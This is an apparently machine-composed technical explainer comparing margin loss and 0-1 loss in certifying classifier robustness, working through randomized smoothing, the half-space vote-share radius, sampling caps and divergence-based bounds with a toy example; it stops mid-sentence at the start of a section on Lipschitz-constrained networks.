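# Margin loss and 0-1 loss in certifying classifier robustness under noise

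## Scores, margins, noise and what a robustness certificate states

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of object in a photograph. Neural networks label ordinary inputs well, but a change too small for a person to notice can flip the label. Researchers have known about these changes, called adversarial perturbations, since about 2013, and stronger attacks later broke many of the defences they proposed. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical proof that no perturbation from a stated set can worsen a particular classifier's performance beyond a stated bound.

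A robustness proof needs a measure of performance. The 0-1 loss measures only whether the predicted label is correct, while a margin loss measures how much the correct label outscored the others. The choice of loss determines which facts about the network the proof uses, and so how large a perturbation it can cover.

### Scores, margins and a toy case

Most classifiers compute numbers first and a label second. The score function $f$ maps an input $x$ to one number per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest number. If $y$ is the right class, the margin is

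$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

The margin is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The right class is unknown in deployment, so a certificate uses the top score minus the second-highest, which is the margin with the predicted class in place of $y$.

As a toy case, suppose each input is a single number $x$ and the two classes, "positive" and "negative", have scores $x/2$ and $-x/2$. For an input whose right label is positive, the margin is $m(x) = x$. The classifier correctly labels the test point $x = 1$ as positive, and the decision boundary, where the label changes, is at 0, exactly 1 away. A method that certifies a distance of 0.3 at this point understates the true distance by 0.7, and a method that certifies 1.1 is wrong because the label changes within that distance.

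### The 0-1 loss and the ramp loss

As a function of the margin, the 0-1 loss is a step. It is 1 when the margin is 0 or below and 0 when the margin is positive. (Counting a tie as an error is the cautious convention.) The ramp loss replaces the step by a slope of width $\gamma > 0$:

$$\ell_\gamma(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & m(x) \le 0 \\ 1 - m(x)/\gamma & 0 < m(x) < \gamma \\ 0 & m(x) \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

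*Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) uses this form and calls it standard in margin-based generalisation theory, the study of how well a trained network does on new inputs.

The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. Both equal 1 when the margin is 0 or negative, and when the margin is positive, the 0-1 loss is 0 and the ramp loss is at least 0. Because the inequality holds at every input, it also holds for averages and for the worst case over perturbations. A proof that the average ramp loss is at most 5% therefore also proves that the error rate is at most 5%. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) contains the averaged inequality as a lemma, valid for any fixed rule for breaking ties. At a single input, the 0-1 loss is either 0 or 1, so a proof that the ramp loss is below 1, even if only 0.99, also proves that the 0-1 loss is 0.

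The ramp loss is somewhat pessimistic. With $\gamma = 2$, the test point in the toy case has a ramp loss of 0.5, although the classifier labels it correctly. Over a data set, the average ramp loss lies between the error rate and the share of inputs with a margin below $\gamma$, so a narrow ramp tracks the error rate more closely. But the slope is $1/\gamma$, so with a narrow ramp, a small change in the margin can raise the loss from 0 to 1.

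### Why the choice of loss matters

To get from a loss to a distance, a proof needs a limit on how fast something changes. The usual limit is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish the global Lipschitz constant, which covers all inputs, from a local one, which covers only a chosen region and can be much smaller. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network of standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite $L$, but that ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Designers avoid this problem by building or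 training a Lipschitz-constrained network, for which they know a bound on $L$ in advance.

The 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the toy case, the inputs 0.001 and −0.001 are 0.002 apart and their losses differ by 1, a ratio of 500, and this ratio grows without limit for closer pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. Away from the boundary the loss is constant. It is 0 at $x = 0.001$, $x = 1$ and $x = 1000$, so it does not indicate how far an input is from the boundary. A proof built on the 0-1 loss therefore needs another source of distance information, such as the share of correct labels under noise of a known size. The margin gives a minimum distance to the boundary if its rate of change has a known bound. In the toy case it changes by 1 per unit of distance, so an input with a margin of 1 is at least 1 away from the boundary. Without such a bound, a large margin does not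 guarantee a large distance. For example, the margin function $m(x) = 1000x - 990$ gives the test point a margin of 10, ten times the original, but puts the boundary at 0.99, only 0.01 away.

Like the margin, the ramp loss is a Lipschitz function of the scores. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) shows that a margin loss of width $\gamma$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\gamma$ with respect to the scores, and that the 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant.

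### Certificates as proved bounds

Write $\delta$ for a perturbation and $\|\delta\|$ for its length. The most common set of perturbations is a ball, meaning every $\delta$ of length at most $r$, with length in the ordinary Euclidean sense. To give a feeling for the scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel of an image by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A certificate at $x$ is then a proof that

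$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell(x + \delta) \le c,$$

where $\ell$ is the performance measure and the right label stays fixed while the input moves. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, averages this worst-case loss over the data to define robust risk, and that definition works for any loss. With the 0-1 loss and $c = 0$, the inequality means that every perturbed input gets the right label. With the ramp loss, any $c$ below 1 gives the same conclusion, and a smaller $c$ gives more: the right class keeps a margin of at least $\gamma(1 - c)$ throughout the ball.

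A certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. It is a lower bound on the true distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance, equal to the size of the perturbation it found. If an attack fails, it gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a certificate as sound but not complete, meaning that certifying an input guarantees stability, but failing to certify it does not imply that the input is vulnerable. Complete methods either prove robustness or produce a counterexample. But for ordinary networks with ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise), the task is NP-complete, and Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no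 exact method had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Practical certificates are somewhat looser but faster to compute.

### Noise in three roles

A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging $\delta$ in the ball. An adversary picks it, or an engineer assumes as a precaution that someone might. Writers often call it noise, although it is not random. The classifier passes at an input only if no $\delta$ in the ball produces an error.

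In everyday use, random noise comes from sources such as camera sensors and careless typing. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures robustness to this noise as the probability that the label stays correct when $\delta$ is drawn from a given distribution. That distribution may depend on the input, since sensor noise can increase in the dark parts of an image. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of disturbance in prompts, with typos, stray markup and format changes. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for this softer standard because many applications only need to keep the risk of error below a threshold, even if some perturbations cause errors.

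These two standards can give very different results. In the toy case with perturbations of up to 1.2, the worst one moves the test point from 1 to −0.2 and flips the label, so the classifier fails the worst-case standard. If the perturbation is instead uniformly random between −1.2 and 1.2, the label stays right with probability 2.2/2.4, or about 92%. Wang and colleagues prove that worst-case robustness never exceeds robustness to random noise, provided the noise stays inside the same ball. Gaussian noise doesn't meet this condition because it has no maximum size, so a worst-case certificate of radius $r$ covers only the Gaussian draws shorter than $r$.

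Finally, a designer can add noise on purpose to help prove robustness to worst-case perturbations. Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, perturbs each input many times with Gaussian noise, runs the network on every noisy copy and combines the results into a new, smoothed classifier. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in each coordinate, and the added noise is usually far longer than any perturbation the certificate covers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 194. Cohen and colleagues list results at that noise level for radii of 1 and 2.

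### Votes and averaged scores

There is more than one way to combine the noisy runs. The vote classifier takes the label from each run and outputs the most frequent one. The averaged-score classifier averages the scores and outputs the class with the largest average. Delattre and colleagues treat both as one construction,

$$\tilde F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\tau(f(x + \varepsilon))\big],$$

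where $\tau$ turns the scores into probabilities before the averaging. If $\tau$ puts everything on the top class, the result is the vote classifier, and the size of each win drops out. If $\tau$ is the softmax function, which gives every class a graded share, the result is an averaged-score classifier. Voting thus goes with the 0-1 loss, and averaging scores goes with margin losses.

Majority voting and averaging the scores can pick different classes. Suppose class A scores 0.55 and class B scores 0.45 in 60% of the noisy runs, while A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.95 in the other 40%. A wins the vote with 60%, but B has the higher average score, 0.65 to 0.35. In practice the difference in accuracy may be small. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) compared the two rules for combining several networks, rather than noisy runs of one network, and their accuracies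 differed by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

In the toy case both rules give back the original classifier, because smoothing leaves a linear two-class classifier unchanged, as Cohen and colleagues prove. At $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the right label wins 97.7% of the vote and the average margin is exactly 1. Real networks are not linear, and Zhou and colleagues found that for many internal features of language models, the average output under noise differs from the output on the clean input. A smoothing certificate therefore applies to the smoothed classifier, and the network underneath may still be fragile. The certificate also depends on sampling, since nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly. Sampling can produce a false certificate, with a failure probability of at most $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 0.001 and drew 100,000 noisy copies per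 image.

### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate computed without the right label can show only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues observe that if the classifier is wrong at $x$, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout a neighbourhood. In the toy case, the classifier labels an input at −2 "negative" with a valid certified radius of 2, although the right label is "positive". Such certified errors are common on real data. When Zargarbashi and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could certify 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified. About 14% of the images therefore had a wrong prediction that was certified as stable.

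The standard measures therefore also require correctness. Robust accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose label no perturbation of length up to $r$ can change. Computing it would require the true distance to the boundary at every input. Certified accuracy uses the certified radius instead, so it cannot be higher than robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of error from sampling. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly. The 18-point gap includes both images whose label some perturbation within that radius could change and images for which the proof was too weak.

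Cohen and colleagues tested how tight their certificates were by attacking images that the smoothed classifier had labelled correctly and certified. They found an adversarial perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of these images, and within twice the radius for 53%. For that 53%, the certified radius was at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial perturbation. For the rest, either there was no adversarial perturbation within twice the radius or the attack failed to find one.

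## How the 0-1 loss certifies a radius, and why the radius shrinks with the noise

The vote classifier ignores the network's margin on each noisy copy, so a proof about it has little information to use. If $p$ is the share of noisy copies that the network labels correctly, the average 0-1 loss over the noise is $1 - p$. Cohen and colleagues compute a certified radius from just this number and the noise level $\sigma$. The radius can be very good when $p$ is known exactly. In practice $p$ is estimated from a finite sample, and then a small $\sigma$ forces a small radius, however far away the decision boundary is.

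### From a vote share to a radius

Let $h(z) = 1$ if the network gives the input $z$ the right label and $h(z) = 0$ if it does not, so that $h$ is 1 minus the 0-1 loss. The vote share at $x$ is

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

When an adversary moves the input by $\delta$, all the noisy copies move by $\delta$ too, and the vote share changes to $p(x + \delta)$. The right label keeps winning as long as this share stays above 1/2. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it uses the worst case among all functions $h$ with vote share $p$ at $x$, which is the one with the smallest vote share at $x + \delta$.

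Some points $z$ become more likely when the noise moves and others become less likely. The ratio of the new density to the old one at $z$ is

$$\frac{\mu_1(z)}{\mu_0(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies along the direction of $\delta$, and it increases in that direction. A function loses the most votes if it is right at the points with the lowest ratios and wrong everywhere else. Those points form a half-space $S$, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to $\delta$. The vote share $p$ fixes where the boundary lies:

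$$S = \{z : \delta^\top(z - x) \le \sigma \|\delta\|\, \Phi^{-1}(p)\}.$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, confirms that no other function does worse. Let $t$ be the density ratio on the boundary of $S$, so that $\mu_1 \le t\mu_0$ inside $S$ and $\mu_1 > t\mu_0$ outside. For any $h$ with vote share $p$ at $x$,

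$$p(x+\delta) - \mu_1(S) = \int_{S^c} h\,\mu_1 - \int_S (1-h)\,\mu_1 \;\ge\; t\left(\int_{S^c} h\,\mu_0 - \int_S (1-h)\,\mu_0\right) = t(p - p) = 0.$$

The half-space therefore has the lowest vote share after the shift. Along the direction of $\delta$ the shifted noise is a normal variable with mean $\|\delta\|$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$p(x + \delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

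The right side exceeds 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In the toy case, the test point $x = 1$ had a vote share of 97.7% at $\sigma = 0.5$. The inverse normal function turns 0.977 into 2, so the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is the true distance to the boundary.

With more than two classes, a bound on the runner-up's share $p_B$ can give a larger radius. The general formula is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. If the right label gets 45% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, this gives $0.58\sigma$, whereas the simpler formula certifies no radius because $p$ is below 1/2. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless set $p_B = 1 - p$ in their experiments, which reduces the general formula to the simpler one.

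Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. The half-space is itself a possible classifier with the observed share $p$, and its vote flips just beyond $r$. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires another fact about the network, such as the size of its scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would change no votes, so the certificate would stay the same.

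The theorem also requires $p$ to be a share of all the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that drop some copies before counting, for example those on which the network has low confidence. If such a system drops nine copies in ten and one label wins 90% of the rest, that label may hold only 9% of the original votes, so it is an error to put 0.9 into the radius formula. In their one-dimensional example, a confidence filter leaves the winning label with 57.6% of the remaining votes at a point 0.1 from the boundary. The formula then gives a radius of 0.19, which certifies a ball in which the label changes. Counting the dropped copies in the denominator, and bounding the two labels' shares separately, gives exactly 0.1. They also found label changes inside such miscalculated radii for a confidence filter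 that other researchers had released.

### ImageNet certificates since 2019

The first large test was ImageNet. Besides the 49% at radius 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 37% at radius 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The larger radii needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. In 2019 no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet.

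The theorem has stayed the same since then, but the networks it is applied to have improved. Many designers now put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) build on such a system and choose the noise level separately for each image. They prove that the vote certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant within the certified ball. A second smoothed network picks $\sigma$ and certifies that the choice is stable, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet they report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation at inference.

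Lipschitz-constrained networks now compete with smoothing at this scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones. Their certificates involve no sampling and have no failure probability.

The main complaint about smoothing is how much computation it takes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tight certificate usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. The paper's method replaces most of those runs with a linear approximation of how the network responds to noise, and is up to 494 times faster on small devices. Its confidence interval covers samples drawn from the approximate distribution, so the certificate also depends on how good the approximation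 is.

Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 runs per image for the ImageNet results at radius 0.14. They then replaced the certificate with a test that needs one run, plus 50 to choose the label, which cut the total number of runs by a factor of 39. The test gives a weaker guarantee than the certificate. It limits how often it accepts a prediction that a perturbation has flipped, on average over future inputs, but guarantees nothing about any particular input.

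### With the exact vote share, small noise does no harm

The formula $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ has $\sigma$ as a factor, which makes it look as if the radius must shrink with the noise. But $p$ changes with the noise too. Take a point at distance $\rho$ from a flat boundary. A noisy copy gets the wrong label only if the noise moves it more than $\rho$ towards the boundary, so

$$p = \Phi(\rho/\sigma), \qquad r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(\rho/\sigma)\big) = \rho.$$

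The two effects cancel exactly, so the radius in the toy case is 1 whether $\sigma$ is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for every linear two-class classifier in any number of dimensions.

For a curved boundary, the cancellation is only approximate at ordinary noise levels, but it becomes exact as $\sigma$ tends to 0. Suppose the nearest wrongly labelled region is at distance $\rho$ from $x$ and has some volume there. As $\sigma$ falls, the probability that the noisy input lands in that region behaves like $e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}$, apart from factors that change more slowly. Substituting this into $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives a radius that tends to $\rho$.

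The noise must be smaller when the input has more coordinates $d$. A standard concentration inequality guarantees a radius of at least $\rho - \sigma\sqrt{d}$, the distance minus the typical length of the noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, so with $\rho = 1$ this lower bound is positive only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.0026.

The certified radius vanishes at small noise levels because we can only estimate the vote share from a finite number of samples, not because of the 0-1 loss alone. The exact vote share would determine the distance to the boundary. But when the noise is small, different distances can give shares of wrong votes too close to zero to tell apart by sampling. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the test point's share of wrong votes is $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$. If the boundary were at distance 0.5, half as far away, the share would be $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. In either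 case, 100,000 samples would probably contain no wrong votes.

### The cap from sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate $p$ in two steps. They first draw 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label. Then they draw $n = 100{,}000$ fresh copies, count the number $k$ that get this label, and compute a lower bound on its true share. The copies have to be fresh because the label was selected for being the most frequent in the first batch, where its share may exceed its true share by chance.

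The lower bound is one end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, a confidence interval for proportions from 1934. It is the value $\underline{p}$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or more successes in $n$ trials is $\alpha$. If the true share were below $\underline{p}$, the chance of seeing $k$ or more successes would be less than $\alpha$. The calculation does not use a normal approximation, so it remains valid when $p$ is very close to 1.

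The best possible outcome is that all $n$ copies agree. The chance of that is $p^n$, so the lower bound solves $\underline{p}^{\,n} = \alpha$, and the radius cannot exceed

$$r_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, $\alpha^{1/n}$ is 0.999931, so the certified radius can be at most $3.81\sigma$. This cap applies even to a network that gives every input the same label and so has no decision boundary.

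If an input lies $3.81\sigma$ from a flat boundary, about 7 in 100,000 noisy copies would cross it, and the chance that none of the 100,000 do is 0.001. So when all 100,000 votes agree, we can rule out a flat boundary closer than $3.81\sigma$ at the chosen failure probability, but not one just beyond it.

In the toy case, the cap does not limit the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$. About 97,725 of the copies get the right label, and the certified radius is about 0.99, close to the true distance of 1. At $\sigma = 0.1$ every copy gets the right label, and the radius is 0.38. At $\sigma = 0.01$ it is 0.038. The classifier and its boundary are the same in all three cases, but the certified radius is 26 times smaller at $\sigma = 0.01$ than at $\sigma = 0.5$, even though a larger share of the copies get the right label.

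More samples help very little. The number needed depends on the desired radius as a multiple of $\sigma$. With all copies agreeing and $\alpha = 0.001$ it is:

| Desired radius | Noisy copies needed |
|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | 40 |
| $2\sigma$ | 301 |
| $3\sigma$ | 5,114 |
| $4\sigma$ | about 218,000 |
| $5\sigma$ | about 24 million |
| $10\sigma$ | about $9 \times 10^{23}$ |

For a multiple $k$ well above 1, the number of copies needed grows like $\ln(1/\alpha)\,k\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{k^2/2}$. The last row gives the number needed to certify a radius of 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.05$. The test point is at distance 1 from the boundary, twice the certified radius, so this certificate would be true, but at a billion copies per second it would take about 29 million years. Going from 100,000 copies to a million raises the cap only from $3.81\sigma$ to $4.35\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, relaxing $\alpha$ from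 0.000001 to 0.001 raises the cap only from $3.64\sigma$ to $3.81\sigma$.

In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops abruptly to zero, which they attribute to this cap. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the drop comes at radius 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1 is zero. Their summary table pairs the 19% at radius 2 with $\sigma = 0.5$, which is probably a slip, because with 100,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.001$ no certificate at that noise level can exceed 1.91. The figure most likely belongs to $\sigma = 1$.

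Using more noise raises the cap, and large radii require it. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100,000 samples, for example, needs $\sigma$ of at least 0.13. But networks become less accurate as the noise grows. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on noisy images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, accuracy was 95.4% at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 82.4% at $\sigma = 0.5$. For networks trained only on clean images, Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy degrades sharply. An ordinary network therefore works well only at low noise levels, where votes certify only small radii. A margin loss can remove this conflict if the network's Lipschitz constant is known.

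*Dual Randomized Smoothing* chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image, which eases the conflict but does not remove it. An image that the network recognises under heavy noise can get a large $\sigma$ and a large radius, while one that it recognises only under light noise gets a small $\sigma$, and the cap for that $\sigma$ still limits its radius.

The cap can also distort comparisons between classifiers. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular summary statistic, the certified radius averaged over a test set, with misclassified inputs counted as 0. It compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with $\sigma = 1$. One always outputs the same label, so its votes are unanimous on every input but correct on only half of them. The other gets 90% of the votes right on every input. The constant classifier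 scores higher with 50 samples per input (0.565 against 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

A tiny improvement on an easy input can raise the average radius more than a large improvement on a hard one, because the radius rises steeply near $p = 1$. Differentiating $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives a slope of $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\, e^{r^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is $2.5\sigma$ at $p = 1/2$ and above $3{,}500\sigma$ at the cap for 100,000 samples. Sun and colleagues found that training methods designed since 2019 raise the average radius partly through such small gains on easy inputs, but give lower vote shares on hard inputs than plain training with noise does. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p$ instead of the average radius.

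### Proofs that shrink even when the vote share is exact

The half-space argument gives the largest radius that can be proved from $p$ and the Gaussian shape of the noise alone. Other proofs use less of this information and only compare how much the noise distribution changes when its centre moves by $r$ with the change needed to bring the vote share from $p$ down to 1/2. These proofs are often easier to extend to other kinds of noise, but several give a radius that shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$ even if $p$ is exactly 1.

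The simplest uses only the greatest slope of the averaged 0-1 function $p(x)$. Its rate of change in a direction $u$ of length 1 is $\mathbb{E}[h(x+\varepsilon)\,u^\top\varepsilon]/\sigma^2$. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when $h = 1$ exactly where $u^\top\varepsilon$ is positive, and then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(u^\top \varepsilon, 0)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

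Going from $p$ to 1/2 at this rate takes a distance of $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\,(p - \tfrac12)$. At $p = 1$ that is $1.25\sigma$, or 0.0125 in the toy case at $\sigma = 0.01$.

The slope argument gives too small a radius because it applies the greatest slope everywhere. The vote share can change that fast only near $p = 1/2$, and at $p = 0.999$ its greatest possible slope is over 100 times smaller. A better argument applies a Lipschitz bound to $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ instead of $p(x)$. Cohen and colleagues cite two later papers from 2019 that prove this transformed share changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$ everywhere. It must fall from $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ to 0 before the label can flip, which takes a distance of at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the exact radius.

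A second weak proof uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give its value for two Gaussian distributions with centres $r$ apart as $2\Phi(r/2\sigma) - 1$. "The network is right" is one such event, so its probability cannot fall by more than this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) states the general principle: the smoothed prediction cannot change while the total variation distance is small enough compared with the gap between the vote shares. For two classes the condition is $2\Phi(r/2\sigma) - 1 < p - \tfrac12$, which gives

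$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{p}{2} + \tfrac14\right).$$

At $p = 1$ the radius is $2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(3/4) \approx 1.35\sigma$. This is slightly better than the slope bound, but it also shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$.

Relative entropy does better, but only with the two distributions in one order. The relative entropy $D(P\|Q)$ is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over samples from $P$. For two Gaussians with centres $r$ apart, it is $r^2/2\sigma^2$ in either order. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to both sets of samples cannot increase it. Reducing each noisy copy to "right" or "wrong" therefore leaves two biased coins whose relative entropy is at most $r^2/2\sigma^2$. For the label to flip, the second coin's probability of "right" must be 1/2 or less.

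Put the shifted distribution first, and a flip requires a relative entropy of at least $-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)$. The certified radius is then

$$r = \sigma\sqrt{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}.$$

At a distance $\rho$ from a flat boundary, $1-p$ behaves like $e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}$ as the noise falls. The logarithm then contributes $\rho^2/2\sigma^2$, so the radius does not vanish but tends to $\rho/\sqrt2$, about 29% less than the true distance $\rho$.

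With the original distribution first, the relative entropy needed for a flip is $\ln 2$ minus the entropy of a coin with bias $p$. This is at most $\ln 2$, so the radius never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 1.18\sigma$. Khilji and colleagues prove that putting the perturbed distribution first always gives a radius at least as large. The two orders differ because relative entropy averages a log-ratio over samples from whichever distribution comes first. When $p$ is near 1, the classifier labels almost all samples from the original noise correctly, so errors contribute almost nothing to that average, however large their log-ratio.

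A relative-entropy bound of this kind appears as a special case in the early work on smoothing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved on a certificate that other researchers had derived from differential privacy, the theory of releasing statistics without exposing individuals. They used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order $a$ that becomes relative entropy as $a$ tends to 1. Between the two Gaussian distributions its value is $ar^2/2\sigma^2$. For two classes, their radius is

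$$r = \sup_{a > 1}\; \sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{a}\ln\big(2M_a\big)}, \qquad M_a = \left(\frac{p^{1-a} + (1-p)^{1-a}}{2}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

Cohen and colleagues rederive this bound from the data processing inequality and describe it as moderately smaller than their own. With exact $p$ and a fixed order above 1, the radius tends to $\rho/\sqrt{a}$ as the noise falls. The best order also moves towards 1, so the optimised radius tends to $\rho$.

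These are the radii for the toy case's test point, whose true distance to the boundary is 1:

| Analysis | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.01$ | Small-noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space, exact $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\rho$ |
| Rényi divergence, best order, exact $p$ | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.99 | $\rho$ |
| Relative entropy, shifted noise first, exact $p$ | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | $\rho/\sqrt2$ |
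| Total variation, exact $p$ | 0.64 | 0.135 | 0.0135 | $1.35\sigma$ |
| Greatest slope, exact $p$ | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | $1.25\sigma$ |
| Relative entropy, original noise first, exact $p$ | 0.54 | 0.118 | 0.0118 | $1.18\sigma$ |
| Half-space, 100,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.038 | $3.81\sigma$ |

Sampling also limits the radii from the better divergence bounds. With 100,000 agreeing votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the Rényi radius is at most $3.2\sigma$ and the better relative-entropy radius is at most $2.9\sigma$. So for Gaussian noise and an ordinary vote, the half-space bound is the best choice whether $p$ is exact or estimated.

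The looser proofs are useful where the half-space bound is hard to compute or does not apply. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains that a divergence proof replaces the set of shifted noise distributions with the larger set of all distributions within a certain divergence of the original. The larger set includes distributions that no shift of the input could produce, and guarding against them makes the certified radius smaller. But relative entropy and Rényi divergence are easy to compute for many kinds of noise.

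The half-space bound does not apply directly to filtered votes. Khilji and colleagues give an example in which the filter keeps only noisy copies in two narrow bands and the boundary is 0.1 away. The certificate that counts the dropped copies gives a radius of 0.041, and a relative-entropy bound on the surviving copies gives 0.095. The ordinary vote formula applied to the survivors gives 0.119, which is wrong because it exceeds the distance to the boundary.

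The 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues applies the Rényi divergence to a different guarantee. It concerns a network that adds noise once and outputs whatever label results, without a vote, and it bounds how much an attack can raise the error rate over the whole data distribution. For Gaussian noise on the input and attacks of length up to $r$, the increase is at most

$$1 - e^{-ar^2/2\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-H}\big],$$

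where $H$ is the entropy of the network's random output at an input, and is 0 if the noise never changes the label there. Even in that best case, with $a = 1$, the bound allows an increase of 39 percentage points for attacks as long as $\sigma$. For attacks five times as long it allows more than 99.999 points, so it guarantees almost nothing. It never yields a radius for an individual input, but the attacks it can usefully cover shrink in proportion to the noise, as they do for the total variation and slope bounds.

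## How a Lipschitz-constrained network turns a margin into a radius

The vote certificate infers an input's distance from the decision boundary from how often noise crosses that boundary. If the designer knows a bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the score function, the margin gives a distance directly. This takes one run of the network and no sampling. The certified radius is

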